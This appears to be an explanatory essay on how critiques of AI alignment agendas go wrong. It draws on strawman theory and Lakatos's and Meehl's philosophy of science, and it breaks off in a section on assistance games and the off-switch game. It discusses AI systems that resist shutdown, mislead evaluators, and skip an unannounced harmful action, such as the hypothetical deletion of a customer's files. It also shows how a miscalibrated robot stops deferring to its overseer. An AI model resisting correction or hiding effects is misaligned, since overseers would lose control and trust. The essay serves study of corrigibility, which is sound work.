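# Why critiques of AI alignment agendas miss: strawmen, moving targets and claims that cannot fail

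## What is an alignment agenda, and what does it mean to critique one?

AI alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make artificial systems do what people intend. The worry behind it is older than the field. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces it back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Developers can't give a machine an intention directly, so they give it something measurable that stands in for the intention. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and this proxy. For example, people know roughly what safe and comfortable driving is, but no one knows how to write it out in full as a score for a self-driving car's computer to work towards.

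Researchers have proposed many ways to close that gap. The larger proposals are called alignment agendas. Each is a line of research with its own assumptions and expected benefits. Critics often reject whole agendas, and in the disputes that follow, proponents tend to complain that the critic attacked a view nobody holds, while the critic complains that the view changes whenever someone attacks it. Judging who is right requires some knowledge of how AI systems are developed and what claims an agenda involves.

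### How developers train an AI system

A modern AI system is, at its core, a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that encode a sentence or a picture, passes them through layers of simple connected units, and outputs numbers that encode an answer. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. Each training step runs the network on some examples, scores the output against an objective, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the score. Training repeats this step a vast number of times.

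The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the training of general-purpose systems such as chatbots into two stages. In pre-training, the network is trained on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, the objective is usually to predict what comes next. In post-training, developers adapt the network by training it further on examples they have picked, or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from people's judgements of the outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks the answer, as in mathematics or coding.

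Developers don't write an AI system's behaviour by hand. Even Constitutional AI, which starts from written principles, uses them to generate feedback for training. Developers choose the objective and the examples, and training produces weights that score well, though developers understand poorly how those weights work. The safety report describes two ways this can produce a misaligned system, meaning one whose behaviour tends to conflict with what people intended. In goal misspecification, the objective is a bad proxy for what people want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at getting them correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent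 ignored it and went to the old place. The reward was correct, but during training the agent earned the same score whether its goal was to fetch the coin or to go to that place, so the score gave training no basis for favouring the intended goal.

### Techniques, papers and agendas

An alignment agenda ties techniques and papers, including many that nobody has written yet, into an argument that this line of work will help make advanced AI do what people intend. The steps in that argument, from a piece of research to a safer outcome, are the agenda's theory of impact. An agenda is broader and less sharply defined than a single technique or paper. A technique is a procedure that people can use for any purpose. For example, a company can use RLHF to make a chatbot more pleasant without holding any view about the long-run dangers of AI. A paper reports something specific, such as the measured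 effect of a technique on a certain model.

Taking up an agenda means taking on four commitments, and an invented example will help to keep them apart. Suppose that a group of researchers propose "forecast auditing". Before an AI agent (a system that acts on its own, by running code or sending emails, say) takes any action, it must write down what it expects the action to bring about. The group compare each forecast with what happened, train the agent to forecast accurately, and read the forecasts for effects that nobody asked for. They are committed to:

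1. A view of the danger. The group fear an agent that pursues an aim its developers did not intend, and whose harmful steps nobody recognises until afterwards. Someone who worries mainly about criminals with AI tools needs a different agenda.
2. A bet on how developers will build AI. Forecast auditing presupposes agents that act in separate steps, can put their expectations into words, and work slowly enough for someone to read them.
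3. A method, here the cycle of forecasting, comparing, training and reading.
4. A claim about how much the method achieves. The group might say that it will catch many careless mistakes by the next few years' agents, or that it solves half the problem and other agendas must solve the rest, or that an agent trained this way will stay safe however capable it becomes.

These can fail separately. If developers switch to agents that plan without putting anything into human language, the bet fails and the method has nothing to read, but every experiment the group published remains correct. The claim about how much the method achieves also determines which objections matter. The objection that a clever enough agent could write misleading forecasts is nearly fatal to the ambitious version but barely affects the one about careless mistakes.

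### What a critique of an agenda asserts

The reviewer of a paper on forecast auditing asks whether the sample was large enough, the comparison was fair, and the conclusion follows from the data. A critic of the agenda can accept the paper on all three points, but claims that the work, even if it succeeds, will not deliver the benefit its proponents promise.

*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay subtitled as a postmortem, makes this charge against most alignment research at once. It imagines a newcomer, Alice, who spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even where people cannot check. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Another newcomer, Bob, spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and gets small but tangible results.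 A peer reviewer might find no mistake in Bob's work, and the essay does not dispute his results, but it denies that they bear on any likely bottleneck. It adds that Bob keeps his funding because funders can easily see results but can hardly tell whether they are useful.

Many alignment agendas aim at systems more capable than those researchers can test now, so critics and proponents often can't settle a dispute by building the thing and seeing whether it works, as they could in most engineering. Researchers also disagree about how much success on present systems predicts. The argument therefore depends on assumptions and on the texts in which proponents state them, so it matters a great deal that the critic has the right text. *The Field of AI Alignment* mostly does not examine those assumptions. It concedes that nearly every researcher has some story about why their work is not like Bob's,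 says that replying to each would take hundreds of pages, and links to arguments elsewhere. That may be fair in an essay for people who already agree, but a researcher whom it accuses does not learn from it which of their own claims is wrong.

### Four ways to miss

A critic may attack a version of an agenda that its proponents never held. For example, a critic of forecast auditing might accuse a group of assuming that an AI agent would never lie in its forecasts, when the group trains against misleading forecasts because it expects some. Careful critics can make this mistake too. In a story in *The Field of AI Alignment*, the head of an AI company adopts one thinker's view of safety because it is the easiest to reconcile with racing ahead, and then an even more convenient version spreads through the company. A critic of that version is responding to a view that people at the company hold,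 but the thinker can truthfully say he never held it.

A critique may also target a view that the group once held but has since given up. A proponent might answer, "We stopped relying on human readers two years ago, and you are still quoting our first paper." The quotation is accurate but out of date. How much blame the critic deserves surely depends on where the correction appeared. If it is deep in a comment thread and newcomers still start with the first paper, most readers would make the same mistake.

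Sometimes the proponent moves while the argument is going on. The group raise money on the promise that forecast auditing will keep superhuman systems safe, a critic objects to the promise, and the reply comes back: "All we ever said is that forecasts are handy for finding bugs." The objection was good against the claim that brought in the money, and now it looks like an attack on something modest and sensible. (If the group go back to the large claim once the critic has left, philosophers call the manoeuvre a motte-and-bailey.)

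In the remaining case, the proponent keeps the same claim but accepts nothing as evidence against it. A group's leader might blame a wrong forecast on not training the agent for long enough, without ever having said how long would be enough. Researchers may reasonably protect a young idea for a while, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos described how they do it, by adjusting a protective belt of assumptions around a hard core that they will not give up. But an agenda also needs a failure condition, an observation named in advance that would lead its proponents to drop it or cut it back. Critics can also fail to say what would prove them wrong. According to *The Field of AI Alignment*, people who flinch from the hard problem will always find a rationalisation, and will promptly find another when someone argues them out of it. Its list of rationalisations includes saying that one is working on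 an easier version in the hope of some marginal progress. For some people that is true, and they have said so from the start. If a critic treats every reply as a rationalisation, no reply can count as evidence against the criticism.

Critics can avoid attacking views that nobody holds, or that their holders have dropped, by reading more of the work, including later texts. More reading does not help when a proponent retreats from a claim under criticism or never says what would count as failure.

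### Kinds of strawman

A strawman is a version of a view that is easier to attack than the one its holders actually hold. Walton and Macagno (2019), in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, take three requirements for a strawman from an older logic textbook: the critic attributes a position to someone, that person's real position is different, and the critic attacks the attributed position as though it were the real one. A critic who says "suppose somebody believed this" is therefore not strawmanning, because they haven't attributed the position to anyone.

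For a long time, textbooks recognised only one form of straw man, the distortion of an opponent's argument. Talisse and Aikin added a second in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006). *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) explains that the first form misrepresents the strength of a particular argument, while the second misrepresents the strength of the whole opposition by picking a weak member of it to answer. Aikin and Casey's *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016) counts three forms: the straw man, the weak man and the hollow man.

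A critic can misquote someone by dropping one word. The forecast auditors write that forecasts will catch many harmful plans, and the critic says they believe forecasts will catch harmful plans. Walton and Macagno distinguish this from quoting someone's exact words but changing the context, as when a critic presents a sentence about present-day chatbots as a remark about superhuman machines.

A critic commits the weak man fallacy by refuting a weak argument that someone really made and treating the whole position as refuted, which requires no misquotation. In *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014), an earlier conference version of Aikin and Casey's paper, a defender of local food gives several reasons for it, including saving fuel and supporting local farms. Her critic refutes the fuel argument and calls the whole movement ludicrous. A critic of an alignment agenda does the same by correctly refuting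 an excited student's blog post, which says that forecast auditing solves alignment, and then declaring the agenda dead.

A critic who attacks a hollow man has no one to quote. For example, "Some people in AI safety think that a machine which keeps a diary can't hurt anybody" doesn't identify anyone who thinks so. *Don't Feed The Trolls* says that hollow men are often marked by the phrase "some say", which protects the speaker from a charge of lying because it names nobody.

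Aikin and Casey consider these moves fallacious only when they are used to shut down discussion or to portray the other side as not worth hearing. A teacher may exaggerate a pupil's fault so that the pupil notices it, and a bad argument with many adherents is worth refuting. This seems right for alignment too. The popular version of an agenda may have far more believers than the researchers' version, and somebody ought to answer it. That critic only has to add that the researchers' version has not been refuted.

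### When the critic is right and hears "strawman" anyway

Some misstatements of a position don't affect the argument against it. Skeptic Ink's *the use and misuse of straw men in argumentation* (2014) gives the example of a biologist who uses geological features to argue against a creationist's belief that the Earth is 4,000 years old. The creationist actually believes it is roughly 6,000 years old, but the evidence counts equally against that. If a critic of forecast auditing argues that agents can learn to write misleading forecasts, but wrongly says that the group checks every action when it checks one in ten, the group's correction is accurate but doesn't answer the criticism.

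Other cases are less clear. Walton and Macagno discuss a citizen who wants to ban beer and wine advertising on radio and television because it encourages teenagers to drink. An industry representative answers that people have drunk for thousands of years and nobody will get them to stop. The citizen never proposed that people stop drinking, so the reply fits the textbook definition of a strawman. But if nobody can get people to stop drinking, nobody can get teenagers to stop either, and Walton and Macagno allow that the reply has some force.

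Some words also have no settled meaning. In *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, Lewiński (2020) imagines a job interview in which a candidate to head a university department says he has written a number of books on the subject. A committee member can find only one with his name first. The candidate protests that she is twisting his words, since he was counting co-written books, a book in press and a finished manuscript. Lewiński thinks neither of them misrepresents anything, because "book" has no single real meaning, and arguing over which reading should apply is a legitimate part of the dispute. Agendas are full of such words, including "solve", "scale", "help" and "alignment" itself, which can mean conformity to the intentions of a developer, a user or a whole society. Titles can be misread too. Someone who read only the title of *AI Alignment Is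 Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* might set out to refute the claim that no alignment problem has a solution, which the paper expressly disclaims.

According to Lewiński, how charitably a critic should read depends on the setting. Blind reviewers of academic work may read precise terms strictly, while critics in a classroom should give the benefit of the doubt. Alignment researchers argue in journals, on forums and at conferences, often about the same agenda in the same month, so the two sides may disagree about which standard applies.

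A fair critic can also look unfair when a sympathiser later improves the weak view that was criticised. Aikin and Casey call this improvement an iron man. In a 2012 television interview, the journalist Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor to reconcile his party's refusal ever to raise taxes with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised them. Cantor denied that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor with a much better claim, that taxes overall were lower after Reagan's presidency than before it, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. Her question was correct as a challenge to what Cantor said, but it looks ignorant if readers assume he had made the blogger's claim. The same thing happens when a critic answers what a proponent said in a talk, a commenter supplies a stronger version that nobody in the group has put forward, and readers conclude that the critic attacked a strawman.

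An accusation of strawmanning therefore needs its own evidence, which can be hard to get. Walton's *The straw man fallacy* analyses the fallacy as a misrepresentation of someone's commitments, which depend on the kind of conversation they were having. To show that a critique strawmans an alignment agenda, the accuser would have to produce a text, older than the critique, in which the agenda's holders state the view they say they hold.

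## When may researchers keep defending an idea that evidence seems to refute?

A critic can have the right text and the right claim and still not settle the dispute. Suppose the forecast auditors, the invented group whose AI agents must write down what each action will do, find that an agent has deleted a customer's files without mentioning it in the forecast. The critic concludes that the idea has failed, but the group conclude that the agent needed different training, and carry on. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1930s about when such a reply is reasonable, mostly with physics in mind. The best-known answer comes from Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, who published its fullest version in 1970.

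### What Popper asked for

Lakatos developed his answer in opposition to Karl Popper, in whose department he taught. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if someone can specify in advance an observation that would prove it wrong. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends starlight, which astronomers could check during the solar eclipse of 1919. In a passage that *Heads I win, tails you lose?* reprints, Popper explains that he admired the theory for this risk, since a clear finding of no bending would have refuted it. He contrasted Einstein's theory with psychological theories whose supporters could claim almost any human behaviour as confirmation.

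He also made it a rule of intellectual honesty. In Lakatos's summary (1970, in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*), honest thinkers specify precisely the conditions under which they would give up their position. Popper considered committed Marxists and Freudians dishonest for refusing to do so. A critic who asks the forecast auditors what would change their minds is making Popper's demand.

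Lakatos thought that this demand would condemn good physicists along with the Marxists. In a 1973 radio lecture, which opens Lakatos (1978), *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, he guesses that some Newtonian scientists, asked which experiment would make them abandon Newton, would have been as much at a loss as the Marxists. When Newton published his theory in the 1680s, it was already common knowledge that the theory could not properly explain the motion of the moon. Scientists kept it anyway and used it to make some of the greatest discoveries in physics.

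### Why one failed test does not refute a theory

Refutation also faces a logical difficulty, which the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out before Popper wrote. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation don't by themselves imply anything about what an astronomer will see tonight. To get a prediction, the astronomer has to add the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. If the prediction fails, the astronomer knows that at least one of the laws or added assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't show which. Philosophers often call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, because W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to beliefs in general.

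*Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of a 1990 paper of the same name by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, sorts the added assumptions into four kinds. The forecast auditors' theory is that an agent trained to forecast accurately will reveal harmful effects before it causes them. When they test it, they also rely on:

- theoretical auxiliaries, which are neighbouring theories, such as the theory that the agent draws on the same knowledge when it forecasts as when it acts;
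- instrumental auxiliaries, which concern the tools of the test, such as the assumption that readers recognise a harmful effect when a forecast describes one;
- a ceteris paribus ("all else being equal") clause, which rules out interference, such as somebody updating the agent halfway through;
- the experimental conditions, meaning that staff ran the test as they reported it.

Any of these could explain the deleted files. The group would be foolish to reject the theory before checking whether a colleague had updated the agent the previous night. But they could also keep blaming one assumption after another indefinitely, and Duhem's point gives them no reason to stop.

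### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos's solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, was to judge a whole sequence of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of judging each theory alone. All the theories in a programme share a hard core, which in Newton's programme is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, scientists revise only the protective belt of added assumptions.

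Researchers follow two sets of guidelines: the negative heuristic, which forbids them to blame the hard core for a failure, and the positive heuristic, which gives hints about how to revise the belt. For instance, a Newtonian who sees a planet stray from its expected path checks the assumptions about how the atmosphere refracts light and how light travels through magnetic storms. If none of these assumptions is at fault, the Newtonian may even invent an unknown planet and calculate its position, mass and velocity, as Lakatos notes in the lecture.

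A bad scientist can do all of this too, so Lakatos looked at what the revisions achieve. A programme is progressive if each new theory in the sequence predicts novel facts and some of these predictions turn out to be true. It is degenerating if the revisions predict nothing new or if their new predictions keep failing. A prediction counts as novel only if neither rival programmes nor common opinion would lead anyone to expect it. Edmond Halley observed a short stretch of a comet's path, calculated the rest with Newton's laws, and correctly predicted when and where the comet would return decades later.

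Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. It predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, but it happened in Russia. It also predicted that workers would become poorer, but living standards rose. Marxists explained each failure, but in Lakatos's view they devised every explanation after the event to protect the theory, and none led them to a surprising fact.

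### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that the planet Uranus did not follow the path they had calculated for it. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. He worked out where that planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that place. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025), a paper about quantum physics, treats the episode as a textbook case of a progressive programme.

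Mercury's orbit also failed to match Newtonian predictions. Its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, shifts a little over time, and the pull of the known planets explains all but about 43 arcseconds of the shift per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, this time between Mercury and the sun, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it. In 1915 Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's hard core, accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

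The two proposals had the same form. Both protected the laws by adding a planet, and both predicted where observers would find it, so both risked being wrong. In Lakatos's terms, both were theoretically progressive, but only Neptune was also empirically progressive. It took a search of the sky to show that the first proposal was part of a progressive shift and the second part of a degenerating one. A critic who treats every revision of an agenda as moving the goalposts would have dismissed Neptune. That criticism would have been fair if Le Verrier had proposed a planet that no telescope could ever detect.

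Astronomers did not abandon Newton's theory of gravity when they failed to find the predicted planet Vulcan. Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until a better one arrived, even though Newton's turned out to be wrong. Calling a research programme degenerating is therefore a judgement on its recent record, and the programme may still be the best one available.

Mercury also exposed a flaw in Lakatos's definition. Astronomers had known about the unexplained shift for decades before Einstein, so it was not a novel fact, and Einstein's success in explaining it should have earned him nothing. Lakatos accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar: a known fact counts as novel for a programme if no rival predicts it and nobody designed the hard core to explain it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia entry admits that some readers may find the amendment suspiciously ad hoc, though it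 considers it an improvement.)

### A standard without a deadline

Lakatos set no deadline for a degenerating programme to recover, and he insisted that such programmes sometimes do. His friend Paul Feyerabend, also a philosopher of science, concluded that Lakatos's standard forbids nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this objection as a dilemma. If funders use the standard to cut off degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered, and Lakatos will have excluded good science, as he accused Popper of doing. If nobody acts on the standard, it can label programmes as degenerating but cannot stop anyone from pursuing them.

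Lakatos replied that a philosopher can judge how a programme is doing but cannot tell scientists or funders what to do about it. In his view, scientists may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its failed predictions or its lack of predictions. Feyerabend thought Lakatos was giving in to the second half of the dilemma. Lakatos died in 1974, and according to the encyclopedia entry, his letters to Feyerabend contain no developed answer and the problem is still open. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) suggests that Lakatos may have meant his rule of replacing degenerating programmes with progressive ones for historians who reconstruct past science, not for working scientists.

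One of Lakatos's own appraisals shows why he was wise not to give advice. With his active help, his student Peter Urbach argued in 1974 that the research programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating, while its rival explained them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported that younger generations scored far higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not explain that, because the generations were genetically the same, and the environmental programme took the lead.

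Feyerabend is right that the standard gives a funder no rule for when to stop paying. It lets the forecast auditors carry on after three failed predictions, but it forbids them from telling donors that the idea has passed every test so far.

In *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, Branahl (2024) argues that gaps in Lakatos's definitions justify a third, neutral category between progressive and degenerating research programmes. This category would be useful for alignment, where an agenda may depend on systems that no company has built yet. The agenda's proponents can hardly confirm predictions about those systems, but they have not been caught explaining away failures either.

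### How a theory earns a defence

Meehl (1990) asked psychologists whether a theory in trouble contains enough truth to be worth amending, or whether they should abandon it and work on something else. In the longer paper that *Appraising and Amending Theories* summarises, he called the strategy of protecting a hard core by revising the belt a "Lakatosian defence". He argued that it makes sense only for a theory with a strong record, or "money in the bank". A theory builds that record by predicting facts that would be a strange coincidence if it were false. In Meehl's example, nobody is impressed if a theory of the weather correctly predicts some rain next April. People pay attention if it picks out the five days on which rain will fall, and take it very seriously if it also gives the amount on each day.

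On this account, astronomers could reasonably keep Newton's theory despite Mercury's orbit because it had already predicted Neptune and the return of Halley's comet. Meehl thought that most theories in psychology had earned very little of this protection, because their predictions were too easy to satisfy. In a large enough sample, nearly everything correlates with everything else, which he called the crud factor. He cited a personality questionnaire given to thousands of people, in which men and women differed significantly on all but 43 of the 550 items, though fewer than a tenth of the items had been written with masculinity and femininity in mind. In a sample that large, a theory that predicts only the direction of a difference will succeed about half the time even if it is false.

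Meehl also proposed a corroboration index to measure how much credit one result should earn. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, gives the formula:

index = closeness × intolerance

closeness = 1 − (deviation ÷ range)

intolerance = 1 − (tolerance ÷ range)

The range is the spread of values that were plausible before the test. The tolerance is the width of the interval the theory predicted, and the deviation is how far the observed value falls outside that interval, or zero if it falls inside. For example, if a measure runs from −1 to 1, the range is 2. A vague theory might predict any value above 0, while a narrow one might predict a value between 0.1 and 0.3.

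| Prediction | Observed value | Closeness | Intolerance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| above 0 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

With an observed value of 0.4, the vague theory is right and the narrow one is wrong, but the narrow one scores much higher because its prediction was riskier and nearly correct. Meehl intended this. The last row is harder to accept because the narrow theory has the wrong sign and still outscores a vague theory whose prediction was correct. Meehl called the index rough and tentative and meant it to be averaged over many experiments, so a single score should not settle anything. To use the index, people must also agree on the range of plausible values, which is easy for a score from 0 to 100 and hard for something like the damage an AI agent might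 do.

### What an alignment agenda could predict

Lakatos and Meehl judged theories of how the world works, while an alignment agenda is largely a plan for building something. Their methods still fit part of an agenda well, because every agenda makes assumptions about how AI systems behave, and those assumptions lead to predictions.

Suppose the forecast auditors notice that their agents forecast only the next few minutes, while the deletion of the files took effect an hour later. They could then make two predictions they have not yet checked: that most of the unannounced effects in their old logs were delayed, and that agents trained to forecast a whole day ahead will announce such effects. If both are true, their explanation has succeeded, as the prediction of Neptune did. If immediate effects went unannounced just as often, it has failed, as the prediction of Vulcan did, and they should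 say so. The reply "It needed different training" gives them no such prediction to check.

The prediction also has to be one that rival researchers would not make. If the group predict that next year's agents will make fewer careless mistakes, they deserve no credit when it comes true, since people who think forecast auditing is useless expect the same. A prediction that training will raise some safety score may deserve little more, because further training probably shifts many of a model's scores at once, much as nearly every item on Meehl's questionnaire separated men from women. The group would deserve more credit if they stated in advance how large the improvement will be and where it will not appear. Under Zahar's amendment, they also deserve credit if their theory accounts for an odd behaviour that researchers had already documented, provided they did not design the theory around that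 behaviour.

Lakatos also had a way of judging programmes that don't predict observations, which he applied to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. This raised smaller problems, which raised smaller ones still, and he solved enough of them to look busy and successful. By the end, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted a shift to a different problem if the new one was more interesting or important. He called the shift degenerating when researchers solve only problems they created along the way.

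Carnap's case is perhaps a better guide to alignment than Neptune. The forecast auditors begin by trying to catch harmful plans. This requires scoring forecasts, so they study scoring rules, then the wording that makes forecasts easy to score, and five years later they are publishing careful work on the wording of forecasts in a simple game. Every paper may be correct, but a critic can still ask whether any of the results has made it easier to catch a harmful plan, which is close to the complaint about Bob in *The Field of AI Alignment*. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which applies Lakatos to research that models the brain with artificial neural networks, notes that degenerating programmes also often end up confirming very similar ideas over and over. In alignment this might mean repeating last year's experiment on a newer model and getting the same result.

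### What does not carry over

When observers found Neptune, they confirmed something about gravity, the subject of Newton's theory. If the forecast auditors successfully predict how today's agents behave, they confirm their picture of today's agents. But they have also promised that the method will keep working on more capable agents. To support that promise, they need an argument about how today's agents resemble more capable ones, and critics can accept or reject that argument without disputing any of the results.

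The planets also stayed the same while astronomers revised their theories, whereas companies keep changing how they build AI. If developers switch to agents that plan without using words, the forecast auditors have to change their method even though none of their predictions has failed. They are then responding to new circumstances rather than rescuing a refuted idea. The change becomes suspicious if they had promised that the method would work however developers built their agents.

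Lakatos could also be patient. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift as the Earth goes round the sun, and astronomers lost little by waiting nearly three centuries for instruments good enough to detect this. A company that relies on forecast auditing to decide whether to release an agent will act on the claim much sooner, and a mistake could harm people who never heard of the agenda. The company therefore needs stronger evidence than a researcher who merely wants to keep working on the idea. The lack of a better agenda doesn't justify relying on a poor one, since the company can decide not to release the agent.

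Alignment is easier than physics in one respect, because researchers can sometimes test whether a technique works without defending the theory behind it. Meehl accepted ordinary significance tests for this purpose, such as judging a new fertiliser. If a company only wants to know whether forecast training reduces unannounced deletions in the agents it sells now, it can compare agents with and without the training. But the forecast auditors need the kind of credit that Lakatos or Meehl described when they claim that the reduction supports the agenda.

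### Is alignment "pre-paradigmatic"?

Alignment researchers who borrow from the philosophy of science usually borrow from Thomas Kuhn, who used the word "paradigm" for the shared framework within which scientists do their normal work. When an experiment goes wrong during that work, they blame the scientist and not the paradigm. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* explains the claim that alignment does not yet have a paradigm. Researchers largely agree on a cluster of problems, but they have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for addressing them. Dovetail works on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals, so it describes many of its research problems as a search for definitions.

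Some researchers argue against the label on the grounds that Kuhn's account has little clear evidence behind it beyond the cases in his own book, and that many who use the word have not read him and mean different things by it. They also point out that alignment aims to produce a safe machine and not only to understand something, so it may never go through the stages Kuhn described. Among those who accept the label, some want the field to settle on a paradigm so that newcomers can build on agreed methods, while others fear that it would settle too early and commit everyone to the wrong version of the problem.

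Lakatos comes up less often, but one independent researcher has used his terms to argue that work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a degenerating programme, because people keep changing the definition of AGI to match what current systems can do. This argument has two weaknesses. People with opposing views use the term, so it does not belong to a single programme with a hard core. Also, a changed definition counts against its users only if they changed it to rescue a failed prediction.

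Kuhn and Lakatos also differ on how to view a field whose researchers disagree about fundamentals. Kuhn thought that one paradigm usually dominates a mature science. Lakatos thought that competing programmes were normal throughout the history of science, and that each could be judged by its own record. If he was right, proponents can't use the lack of a paradigm to excuse an agenda from criticism, and critics can't use it to dismiss the agenda. Both can look at what the proponents predicted, what happened, and how the proponents changed their assumptions afterwards.

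## Did the corrigibility critiques of assistance games attack the real proposal?

Assistance games are a good first case for these standards because both sides make much of their argument in mathematics, so a reader can check what each critic attacked. The agenda's best-known proponent is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. He and his colleagues want AI systems to start out uncertain about what people want and to learn it from them. They have argued that this uncertainty also gives a system a reason to be corrigible, that is, to let people correct it or switch it off. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI, think a system would lose this reason when people most need it to be corrigible. Russell has replied that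 they misunderstand the proposal.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues gave the first version of assistance games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL, 2016). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from someone's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in using the inverse method alone. First, a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning and adopts the same goal will want coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches a watching robot less than one who stops to show it where the spare supplies are.

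In a CIRL game, a human and a robot act in a shared world and both receive the human's reward. The parameter θ encodes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a prior, a set of probabilities for the values θ might take, and both players know that prior. The reward at each step is R(s, aH, aR; θ), where s is the state of the world and aH and aR are the human's and the robot's actions. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

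"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.52 and that the robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. If she takes the best immediate option, two paperclips, she gains 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gains only 1, but a robot that reads this as a signal makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. The game therefore gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although nobody wrote either goal into it.

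### Why the robot leaves its off switch alone

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a later paper by the same four researchers, models this problem as a game. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, but it does not know U. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

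Assume for now that the human knows U and always chooses correctly. Waiting is then worth U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average weighted by the robot's probabilities. Without the human, the robot can do no better than max(E[U], 0). In every single case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so the same holds on average:

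E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. Her decision gives the robot information that it lacks. The robot would have no reason to leave the switch exposed to lightning, because a random strike would give it no information.

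Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then allowed for human error. Their example is a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and had better not show the toddler a big red off switch. If the robot's probabilities for U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, so the first term multiplies the robot's uncertainty by how well her choices track U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, and the second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she did so at random. The robot does better to wait when it is unsure and the human is reliable, but not when it is nearly certain and the human is as unreliable as a toddler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017),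 which grew out of a MIRIx workshop, extended the result to any set of probabilities and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both were usually unrealistic.

### What a wrong prior does

All of these results take the robot's probabilities as given. Now suppose that a programmer's mistake makes the robot assign probability 0.5 to U = +5 and 0.5 to U = +10, and that the human chooses wrongly 10% of the time.

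| The robot's probabilities for U | Human error | Act | Switch off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (0.6), −20 (0.4) | none | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| +5 (0.5), +10 (0.5) | 10% | 7.5 | 0 | 6.75 |
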